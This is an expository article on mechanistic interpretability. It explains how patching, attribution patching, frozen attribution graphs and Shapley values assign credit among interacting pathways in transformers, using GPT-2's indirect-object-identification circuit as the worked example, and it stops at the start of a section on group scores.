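# Apportioning credit among interacting pathways in a neural network

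## The problem: effects that do not add up

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute and how those computations produce its output. Much of this work is attribution, which means assigning each part a number for how much it contributes to a given behaviour. Researchers usually measure this by removing or replacing the part and recording how much the output changes. If the parts worked independently, the numbers for several parts would sum to the effect of removing all of them at once. In language models they often do not, and researchers have proposed different rules for handling the discrepancy.

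A well-studied case is how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right completion is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model does this and found three attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that copy "Mary" to the output, which it called name movers. Removing all three at once lowered the model's score on the task by only 5 percent. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later measured a drop from 2.57 to 2.29. Other heads had compensated for most of the loss, and removing those heads along with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

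By the simplest measurement, the three heads that write the answer account for a small fraction of it. The measurement is correct, but it gives the effect of removing those heads while all the others remain, and that effect depends on the rest of the model.

### How the parts combine

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, called an embedding, and every layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: at any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small, add information that they take from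 other token positions. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one per layer, transform the vector at each position separately. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, write the two steps by which a layer updates the stream r as

r′ = r + Attention(Norm(r)), then r″ = r′ + MLP(Norm(r′)),

where Norm is a rescaling step. After the last layer and one more rescaling, a matrix turns the stream into logits, which are raw scores for every token in the vocabulary.

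Each layer leaves the earlier content of the stream in place, so information can reach the output by many routes. A path is one such route, a chain of connections from the input through particular components to the output. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, illustrate the idea with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, whose output is

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

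The input x occurs four times in the formula, once per path: straight to the output, through f₀ alone, through f₁ alone, and through f₀ and then f₁. The last two paths enter f₁ as a single sum, f₀(x) + x. If f₁ were linear, f₁(f₀(x) + x) would split into f₁(f₀(x)) + f₁(x), and the output would be the sum of four path contributions. But transformer layers are not linear, and two of their operations multiply contributions together.

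Attention is one of these. A head scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the earlier one. Both vectors are computed from the residual stream. Suppose one component contributes q₁ to the query and k₁ to the key, and another contributes q₂ and k₂. The score is then q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂, and the two middle terms disappear if either component is removed. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one, so more weight on one token means less on the others. The weights then multiply value vectors, which are also computed from the residual stream.

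Normalisation couples the contributions of components that are otherwise unrelated. The network standardises the size of the stream before each head and MLP reads it. Suppose, as a simplification, that it does this by dividing the vector by its length. If one component adds (3, 0) and another adds (0, 4), the sum has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Without the second component, the result is (1, 0), so removing that component raises the first one's contribution from 0.6 to 1 even though the first still adds (3, 0). Elhage and colleagues set normalisation aside in their theory as a variable scaling. This is reasonable for interpreting weights, but the scaling applied to one component's contribution depends on everything else in the stream.

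MLPs also couple pathways, because their neurons apply a nonlinear function to a sum of inputs. If a neuron has a threshold of 1 and receives 0.6 from each of two components, it produces an output only when both are present.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) states the general point as a formula. When an experimenter changes one component, the residual stream still carries everything else around it (the bypass). Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between two inputs and δ_B the change in the bypass. If the later layers are smooth enough, the interaction between the two changes equals δ_Mᵀ H δ_B, where H is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the map from the stream to the output score. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the later layers add the two effects. Otherwise, it generally grows with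 the size of both changes.

### Removing and replacing activations

Ablating a component means overwriting its activation, the vector it outputs on a given input, with something uninformative. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists the three usual choices. Zero ablation sets the activation f(x) on input x to 0, mean ablation sets it to the average of f over a dataset, and interchange ablation, more often called resample ablation, sets it to f(x̃), the activation on some other input x̃. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation in the experiment with the name movers, averaging over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a head outputs a name and removes the information about which name. The choice of replacement can change the result considerably.

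Patching is the more general operation. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves the activations, runs it on a second prompt while overwriting selected activations with the saved ones, and records the change in output. One prompt is clean, meaning that it elicits the behaviour. The other is corrupted; for IOI it might contain three different names, so that no name repeats and there is no single right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions:

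- Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run. It shows which components the model needs in order to keep the behaviour.
- Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run. It shows which components suffice to bring the behaviour back.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric, since the rest of the network is clean in one case and corrupted in the other. In both directions, the changed activation can normally influence every later component. Path patching restricts the change to chosen routes.

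The score in most IOI experiments is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found an average of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. At that value the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". Unlike a probability, the score adds no further nonlinearity, because the matrix producing the logits is linear.

### The heads of the IOI circuit

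A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for IOI with 26 of the model's 144 heads. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. Its seven groups of heads do the following, roughly in order from input to output.

- Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it.
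- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and signal that the name has already occurred and where.
- Induction heads produce the same kind of signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads have copied.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject; there are four) pass the signal to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the name movers' attention to "John".
- Name movers, three in number, attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.
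- Negative name movers, of which there are two, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging avoids heavy losses when the model is wrong.
- Backup name movers, eight in all, are heads that Wang and colleagues picked for their direct effect on the output after the removal of the name movers.

The last label covers a mixed group of eight heads. Four closely resemble name movers, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of those four have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present.

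The list contains one product of the kind described above. S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries, so their main effect on the output depends on the name movers being present.

### From removals to interaction terms

A single function can describe such dependence. Let N be the set of parts under study. For any subset S of N, let v(S) be the model's score when the parts in S keep their original values and the other parts in N are ablated. Then v(N) is the score of the intact model, and v(∅) is the score with every part in N ablated. The values of v depend on the set of prompts, the choice of score and the kind of ablation.

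The interaction term of a group, written m(S), is what the group contributes beyond everything its smaller subgroups contribute. It follows by working upwards from the empty set. The baseline is m(∅) = v(∅), and a single part has m(A) = v(A) − v(∅). For a pair, subtract from the joint score the baseline and both single terms:

m(AB) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅).

With three parts, subtracting the scores of all three pairs takes each single part's contribution away twice, when the joint score contained it only once. The single scores therefore have to come back in, and the baseline then has to go out again:

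m(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(∅).

This is the inclusion–exclusion principle, and the general rule is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of parts in S. The rule loses no information, because adding up m(T) over all subsets T of S gives back v(S) exactly. Mathematicians call the step from v to m the Möbius transform. Game theorists call the terms Harsanyi dividends, and *Distributing Synergy Functions*, a 2023 paper on interaction methods, traces them to John Harsanyi's work of 1963.

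*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) describes the purest case, in which the output rises by an amount c only when every member of a group is present. The group's term is then c and all other terms are zero. In a less tidy case from language, *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) treats the words of a film review as the parts and a sentiment classifier's score as v. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative term, but the pair has a strongly positive one. Masking "never" removes every term that contains it, and the score drops from +0.98 to −0.96.

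Computing the full set of terms requires a separate run for every subset of parts, so n parts require 2ⁿ runs. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have more than 10⁴³.

Two parts are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that a behaviour depends on two paths, A and B, with these scores:

| Paths kept | Score v | Interaction term m |
|---|---|---|
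| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 6 | 6 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 3 |

Let a and b each equal 1 when the corresponding path keeps its original value and 0 otherwise. The whole table then reduces to v = a + 2b + 3ab. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) uses this sum-of-products form for games with any number of players. The term 3ab adds to the score only when both paths are intact.

The contribution of B therefore has no single value. Adding B gains 2 when nothing else is present and 2 + 3 = 5 when A is already there. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) derives the general rule that the gain from adding a part to a group is the sum of all terms that contain the part and nothing else from outside the group.

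Some papers measure the damage from removing parts instead of the score, which flips the sign of the interaction between two parts. Gong and colleagues apply the Möbius transform to the effects of removal. In the example, removing A lowers the score by 4, removing B lowers it by 5 and removing both lowers it by 6, so the interaction is 6 − 4 − 5 = −3. In terms of v, a positive pair term means that the joint effect of two parts is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that their contributions overlap. The term is negative for the name movers and the heads that compensate for them, when each group is treated as one part.

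The terms 1 and 2 clearly belong to one path each, but the 3 depends on both paths, and there are four main ways to assign it. Path patching credits a path with whatever change an intervention on that path produces, so the 3 counts in full or not at all, depending on the state of the other path. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages the gain from adding a part over all orders in which the parts could be added, which gives each path 1.5 of the 3. Variance-based sensitivity analysis, which Guo and colleagues adapted to transformers, varies the parts and measures how much of the output's variance is due to each part or group. *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, by MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, gives interactions their own terms, leaving the 3 undivided as a property of the pair.

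## First position: measure each path by intervening on it

The most direct way to score a path is to change it, leave the rest of the model alone, and record what happens to the output. For example, we can replace the vector a head writes on one prompt with the vector it writes on another, then measure the logit difference. The argument for using only this score is that it doesn't require a rule for dividing credit between paths, and anyone with the weights and the two prompts can rerun the experiment and get the same number. A rule that gives each of two paths half of their joint effect can't be checked this way, because no run of the model produces that half.

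A path's measured effect holds only for the prompts, score and direction of patching used to measure it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore make the dataset part of the definition of a behaviour, so evidence from a narrow set of prompts does not count as support for a broad claim. They work with paths instead of components because some claims can't be stated without them, such as the claim that a head matters only through one of the later heads that read its output.

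### Path patching step by step

To change a single route, a researcher has to give a component two values at once, one for the route under test and one for everything else. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do this by copying parts of the computation. In their two-layer network from the previous section,

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x,

both f₁ and the output read the sum f₀(x) + x. The procedure has three steps.

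1. Wherever two later steps read the same intermediate result, copy the whole computation behind that result, so that each reader has its own. Repeat this back to the input. Each path then starts from a separate copy of x, and the network becomes G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀. With the same value in all four places, G_T equals G.
2. Choose a reference input x_r and a counterfactual input x_c. Feed x_c to the selected paths and x_r to all the others.
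3. Compare the result with G(x_r).

For example, let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z², with x_r = 1 and x_c = 0. The intact output is (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 12. Feeding 0 to x₃, the path through both layers, gives (0 + 1)² + 3 = 4, a loss of 8. Feeding 0 to x₂, the path through f₁ alone, gives (2 + 0)² + 3 = 7, a loss of 5. Feeding 0 to both paths gives 3, a loss of 9, but the separate losses sum to 13.

Researchers mostly use the procedure to test a claim about a whole set of paths. They name the paths they think matter, feed x_c to every other path, and check whether the output stays the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average the change in output over many pairs of inputs and divide it by the average change from replacing the entire input. One minus this ratio is the proportion explained. It is 100 percent if the unnamed paths make no difference, and it can fall below zero.

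Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' main test was on induction heads in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. In a text that contains "Aunt Sally", an induction head at a later "Aunt" attends to "Sally" and raises its logit. On the standard account, the head's query depends only on the current token, its value only on the token it copies, and its key only on a previous-token head, which has marked "Sally" as following "Aunt". The researchers restricted each of these inputs to the route that the standard account gives it, and scored the result on a scale where zero means that the explanation does no better than ignoring the induction heads. The value route explained 64.1 percent, the query route 48.7 percent and the key route 53.3 percent. With all three inputs restricted, the figure was 28.2 percent, and it rose to 48.6 percent when they also allowed routes by which other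 first-layer heads carry the same tokens. The standard account had therefore left out paths that the model was using, and the experiment located some of them. However, the separate figures provide little evidence about interaction, because the metric averages absolute changes in loss, which need not add up even in a network whose paths are independent.

### The path-specific effect and the recanting witness

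Path patching has a counterpart in causal inference called the path-specific effect, which Avin, Shpitser and Pearl describe in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005). They select some of the edges in a graph of variables where a cause Z affects an outcome Y along several routes. In a modified model, each variable responds to the actual values of its inputs along the selected edges, and along all other edges to the values those inputs would have had under a reference setting of Z. The path-specific effect is the change in Y in this model when Z moves from the reference setting to a new one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that path patching computes a deterministic version of this effect, with x_r as the reference and x_c as the new setting. Selecting only the edge from Z to Y gives the natural direct effect, and selecting every other edge gives the natural indirect effect.

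The example in the 2005 paper is AZT, an early AIDS drug with harsh side effects. In a simplified graph, AZT affects survival directly and can cause pneumonia and headaches. Pneumonia leads to treatment with antibiotics, and headaches lead to treatment with painkillers. Pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers also affect survival directly, but headaches do not. A doctor might want to know how AZT would affect survival if the use of antibiotics stayed as it would have been without AZT. The doctor then has to calculate pneumonia's direct effect on survival as though the patient had taken AZT, and its effect on the use of antibiotics as though the patient had not.

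Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it must take one value along one path and a different value along another. A recanting witness is a variable R, other than Z, with a selected path from Z to R and both a selected and an unselected path from R to Y. They proved that whenever one exists, experiments on the variables cannot in general determine the path-specific effect. If the doctor asks about painkillers instead, there is no recanting witness, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

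The proof rests on two models that no experiment can tell apart. In both, a treatment lowers the rate of some complication from two in three to one in three. In the first model, the treatment reverses every patient's outcome, causing the complication in one in three patients and preventing it in the rest. In the second, it prevents the complication in one in three patients and changes nothing for the others. A trial can measure both rates, but it can't show the same patient's outcomes both with and without treatment. The path-specific effect depends on that combination of outcomes, so it can differ between the models. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) later developed a theory of mediation that avoids such combinations, and found that under standard assumptions this theory stays tightly coupled to the older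 one except where there is a recanting witness.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that every component in a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream continues past it through the skip connection. If a researcher selects the route through one head, the stream before that head must take its value from the clean prompt along the selected route and from the corrupted prompt along the bypass, or the reverse.

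A researcher can run the same neural network on both prompts, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment at the same time. Patching combines saved activations from the two runs, so it computes the path-specific effect exactly. But the later layers then receive a mixture of activations that neither prompt would produce alone, and their output can depend on which prompt supplies the activations on the bypass path.

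### Why noising and denoising disagree

Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted one, and M(a) the output of a component M on prompt a. Write Y(a) for the model's score on a, and Y(a, M(a′)) for its score when it runs on a with M's output replaced by M(a′). Noising measures

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)),

the natural indirect effect, and denoising measures

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′),

the pure indirect effect. The names vary. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, used that name for the quantity with everything else in the reference state, which is the PIE here. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele in separating the two.

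Both formulas describe the same swap of M's output, the first in a clean run and the second in a corrupted one. Subtracting the second from the first gives

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′),

so NIE = PIE + INT. This is the pair term m of the previous section, with the component as one part and its bypass as the other. A researcher who patches in both directions has already made all four runs that it requires. The total effect of the change of prompt also splits, into

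Y(a) − Y(a′) = PIE + PDE + INT,

where PDE, the pure direct effect, is Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), the part that the bypass produces without M.

In the two-path example, the score is v = a + 2b + 3ab, where a and b are 1 if their paths are intact and 0 if not. Each path is the other's bypass. Noising A lowers the score from 6 to 2, and noising B lowers it from 6 to 1. When both paths are noised, the score is 0. Denoising only A raises it to 1, and denoising only B raises it to 2.

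| Direction | Path A | Path B | Sum | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Denoising | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Both noising scores include the interaction of 3, so their sum is 3 too high, while the denoising scores leave it out, so their sum is 3 too low. If the interaction is negative, as it is between parts that can substitute for each other, the noising scores are lower than the denoising scores.

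All four scores are correct. Someone who wants to know what the model loses without path A should report 4, and someone who wants to know what A can restore by itself should report 1. Neither number is A's share of the 6, but it is easy to read them that way because papers commonly rank components by their noising scores alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe noising as the current default, so a typical published score includes an interaction with the rest of the model that nobody has measured separately.

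The size of the interaction follows from the geometry of the residual stream. Let Ψ be the function from the stream that M writes to, through all later layers, to the score. Let z′ be the value of that stream on the corrupted prompt. Moving to the clean prompt changes M's contribution by δ_M and the bypass by δ_B. Now define

g(s, t) = Ψ(z′ + s δ_M + t δ_B),

with s and t between 0 and 1. The four runs are the corners of a parallelogram: g(1, 1) is Y(a), g(1, 0) is Y(a′, M(a)), g(0, 1) is Y(a, M(a′)) and g(0, 0) is Y(a′). Therefore

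INT = [g(1, 1) − g(0, 1)] − [g(1, 0) − g(0, 0)].

Each bracket is the effect of moving M, first with the bypass clean and then with it corrupted. It equals the integral of g's slope in the direction of s. The difference between the two slopes is in turn an integral over t of the second derivative, so

INT = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²g/∂s∂t ds dt = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

which is the curvature formula of the previous section, with H̄, the matrix of second derivatives (Hessian) of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

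|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖,

with the maximum taken over the same region. In the numerical case above, f₁(z) = z² has a second derivative of 2 everywhere, and the two paths move its input by 2 and by 1. The interaction is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, which is the gap between the separate losses of 13 and the joint loss of 9.

The interaction is zero if either displacement is zero or if the later layers add the two effects. Published work has examples close to both cases. In a 2020 study of gender bias, Vig and colleagues found that the two directions gave nearly equal scores, and assumed no interaction. Their prompts differed only in a pronoun, "she" or "he", which keeps both displacements small. Additive responses are common in transformers that the compiler Tracr builds from short programs. Each program variable has its own subspace of the stream, and each operation reads only the variables it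 needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such models and found no interaction larger than 10⁻⁵ in 99 of them. Benchmarks made from compiled models are therefore a poor test of how a method handles interactions.

A researcher can narrow the gap between noising and denoising by choosing prompts that are more alike, but the experiment then tests less. If the two IOI prompts differ only in which name occurs twice, both contain a repetition, so the heads that detect repetition respond to both. On such prompts, noising would rank all four induction heads outside the top 26, although one of them ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three different names. Prompts that keep the interaction small can thus hide components whose effects come mainly from that interaction. Patching several components together adds further interactions among them.

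### Estimating the scores with gradients

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every component and every pair of prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. For this reason most large searches rely on attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*. It treats the model as linear near one of the two runs and estimates the effect of restoring a component as

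Δ̂ = (M(a) − M(a′)) · ∂Y/∂M,

with the gradient computed on the corrupted prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield this estimate for every component at once. Nanda put the saving at a factor of about 30,000 for patching each head at each position in GPT-2 XL, the largest model of the GPT-2 family, on a prompt of 100 tokens.

Which patching score the method approximates depends on where the researcher computes the gradient. In the two-path example, the derivative of a + 2b + 3ab with respect to a is 1 + 3b. This is 1 on the corrupted prompt, where b = 0, and 4 on the clean one, where b = 1. These estimates exactly equal the denoising and noising scores, respectively. Even a perfect first-order estimate therefore includes any interaction that is in the corresponding patching score.

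An estimate goes wrong when the output changes nonlinearly as the patch is applied. In the network with f₁(z) = z², restoring the path through both layers moves the input of f₁ from 0 to 2 and raises the output by 4 through f₁. The slope of z² at 0 is zero, so the estimate of this increase is 0. Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the outputs of heads, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He recommended using it to generate hypotheses to test by other means.

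Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching overlooks important components. One is saturated attention. When a head already gives almost all its weight to one token, a small change in the query hardly changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero, even though replacing the query outright may move the weight to another token. They address this by recomputing the softmax with the new query or key and using a linear approximation only from that point on. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

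The other problem is cancellation, in which a component raises the score directly and lowers it by about as much through later layers. A small relative error in one of these two large effects can then make the estimated total far smaller than the true one. Kramár and colleagues recompute the gradients once per layer, each time blocking the route through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They call the method with both changes AtP\*. This average no longer estimates the result of any one intervention, but researchers use it only to rank components, and then patch the highest-ranked ones in full.

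Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced where the remaining error comes from. If a patch changes an activation by δ, the true effect is

Δ = ∇Y · δ + ½ δᵀ H δ + remainder,

where the gradient ∇Y and the Hessian H describe how the final score responds to that activation through the whole rest of the network. The remainder grows with the cube of the size of δ. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Earlier attempts at a correction looked at the curvature of the patched component's own activation function, but this turns out to be nearly irrelevant. Across three families of models, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting with the local value produced errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction.

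The second term is cheap to compute. Differentiating the number ∇Y · δ once more gives the vector Hδ, at the cost of one additional backward pass and without building the matrix H. In the example with z², the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which is the whole of the missing effect. When a patch is too large for a quadratic approximation, Zhang and Wang divide it into K equal steps and correct each step separately, which shrinks the bound on the error by a factor of K². They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

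| Model and task | First-order estimate | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |

On Pythia-410M, the single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual recall, every model in the study still had errors above 30 percent after five steps. Where the correction works, it can change which components a researcher would include in a circuit. For example, one attention head in GPT-2 ranks 7th by its true effect on the IOI task but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it to 12th. Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second term by that of the first to get a reliability score. For this head the score was 1.32, so the neglected term was larger than the estimate.

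None of this brings noising and denoising closer together. Expanding the second-order term for a joint movement of the component and its bypass shows why:

½ (δ_M + δ_B)ᵀ H (δ_M + δ_B) = ½ δ_Mᵀ H δ_M + ½ δ_Bᵀ H δ_B + δ_Mᵀ H δ_B.

The correction supplies the first term on the right, which belongs to M alone. The last term is the interaction. Zhang and Wang leave out the corresponding cross terms between components because they do not affect any single component's score, and because the number of steps needed to compute them all grows with the square of the number of components. A better approximation gets closer to the patching score but does not settle which of the two patching scores to use.

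### Graphs that add up because parts of them are frozen

Another group of methods makes contributions additive by holding the nonlinear steps fixed. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, replaces the MLPs of a language model with a trained substitute whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. It then freezes every attention weight and normalisation scale at its value on a given prompt. This makes the input to each feature an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, so the computation can be drawn as a graph in which the edges into each feature sum to its input.

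Suppose the term 3ab in the two-path example comes from an attention head. Path A sets the head's attention weight, which equals a, and path B supplies the value 3b that the head carries to the output. On the clean prompt the weight is 1. Freezing it at 1 turns 3ab into 3b, so the score becomes a + 5b. A then contributes 1 and B contributes 5, which add up to the full score of 6. But removing A from the real model lowers the score by 4, because the attention disappears too. The frozen graph includes the whole interaction in B's coefficient and doesn't show that it depends on A. A therefore receives its denoising score and B its noising score.

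Ameisen and colleagues describe the same loss in a real model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it does not show why the model attended to that word. The induction mechanism determines this, and it is the only interesting part of the computation. They report finding many prompts for which this gap makes the graphs essentially useless.

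The dependence missing from the frozen model matters as soon as any activation changes. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed activations in an 18-layer model and in its frozen replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes in the two models still pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would give 1). The discrepancies compounded over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. They suspect the cause is the frozen normalisation, because normalisation in the original model rescales every contribution when one of them grows. They therefore use the graphs to generate hypotheses, which they test on the original model.

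Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, keep the original MLPs and freeze their gates as well. Their method, UNPACK, treats both heads and MLPs as φ(S)U, where scores S determine weights φ(S) that select among values U. With the weights fixed, it traces the output backwards and distributes credit at every step. Unlike Anthropic's graphs, it also passes credit to the components that produced the attention. It gives a third of a head's credit to the components that built the query, a third to those that built the key and a third to those that built the value. The equal split is a convention, though Chen and colleagues report that their results are stable under other choices. UNPACK divides a neuron's credit according to the size of its inputs. In the earlier example of a neuron that needs equal inputs from two components, each component gets half the credit, although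 removing either one would reduce the neuron's output to zero.

This credit often agrees with experiments. In models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the strength of a component's edges predicted the damage from cutting them, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.96 among components of the same layer. On the IOI task, the S-inhibition heads were the strongest attention input to the queries of the name movers, as in the circuit of Wang and colleagues. But components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt. When Chen and colleagues switched to prompts with three different names, the components that path patching had identified in layers 2 to 6 dropped out of the traced routes 30 to 70 percentage points more often, while those in the first layer stayed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the first-layer components act like a constant bias, and that a large contribution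 to a computation does not show that a component is necessary for it. They could distinguish large contributions from necessary ones only by comparing prompts, which is also the first step of patching.

Analysing attention separately can recover part of what freezing leaves out. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applies the previous section's expansion of attention scores to features. Each product of a query contribution and a key contribution belongs to a pair of features, one at each position, and the method lists the pairs by size without dividing them. Other terms cover biases and whatever the features don't capture. For "Aunt Sally", the largest pairs suggest that the heads attend to any name and, more specifically, to the names of aunts and uncles. The decomposition stops before the softmax, so it does not directly explain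 why one position receives more attention than the others. Tassis and Crovella (2026) instead look for low-dimensional signals in the stream that cause a head to attend to a particular pair of tokens.

Kamath and colleagues tested their explanation by weakening the feature for names of aunts and uncles in the keys of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This required intervening on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect, so they suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

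## Second position: divide the total fairly with Shapley values

In the two-path example, the noising scores sum to 9 and the denoising scores to 3, but restoring both paths raises the score by 6. To say how much of those 6 points path A accounts for, we need scores that sum to 6. Game theorists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, studying how players should split a payoff they earn together. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that a few conditions completely determine the split. The case for using his rule on a network is that a researcher who wants shares of one total, and accepts those conditions, has no choices left to make about the interactions.

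### Four axioms and their only solution

Let φ_i be the share of part i. The conditions, or axioms, are these:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two parts that add the same amount to every group containing neither of them get equal shares.
- Dummy: a part that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares. The share of a head in an average over many prompts is therefore the average of its shares on the single prompts.

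With n parts, the rule that satisfies them is

φ_i = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · [v(T ∪ i) − v(T)], summed over all groups T without i.

The fraction is the probability that exactly the parts in T come before i when the parts arrive in random order, so φ_i is the average gain from adding i.

The interaction terms m show why no other rule works. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, use the same argument for a more general result. Take a score with a single term, which equals m(R) when every part in R is intact and 0 otherwise. Parts outside R add nothing, so by the dummy axiom they get nothing. The members of R are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency these shares sum to m(R). Each member therefore gets m(R)/|R|. Any v is a constant plus a sum of such scores, so linearity fixes the rest:

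φ_i = Σ m(R)/|R|, summed over all groups R that contain i.

Shapley values split each interaction term equally among its members. In the two-path example, A gets 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 and B gets 2 + 3/2 = 3.5. With two paths, each path's share is also the average of its noising and denoising scores, (4 + 1)/2 for A and (5 + 2)/2 for B. With more paths, the average also covers runs in which only some of the others are intact.

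Single Shapley values can never show whether a model relies on separate effects or on interactions. The scores 2.5a + 3.5b and a + 2b + 3ab have the same Shapley values, but removing A always lowers the first by 2.5, while it lowers the second by 4 if B is present and by 1 if B is absent. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) makes this point, and adds that a part can score zero while taking part in several interactions of opposite sign. The simplest case of a misleading zero is a − 2ab, where A adds 1 without B and subtracts 1 with it.

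*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) also describes the values as the best additive approximation to v. The approximation must be exact for the empty and the full set, and it minimises a weighted squared error over all other groups. For the two paths, it gives 2.5 for A alone and 3.5 for B alone, while the true scores are 1 and 2. Each estimate is 1.5 too high because the approximation leaves out the interaction.

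The Banzhaf value is an alternative that averages the gain from adding a part over all groups of the other parts, weighting each group equally. It is not efficient, meaning that the shares need not sum to the total. If parts A, B and C have a single joint term c, each gets c/4, because the other two are both present in a quarter of the groups, and the shares sum to only 3c/4. However, merging two parts into one gives the merged part the sum of their Banzhaf values, which is not generally true of Shapley values. In the same example, the Shapley value gives each part c/3, but if A and B are merged, the merged part gets c/2 instead of 2c/3, and C also gets c/2. Shapley values in a transformer therefore depend on whether the parts are neurons, heads or layers.

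### Scores for groups of parts

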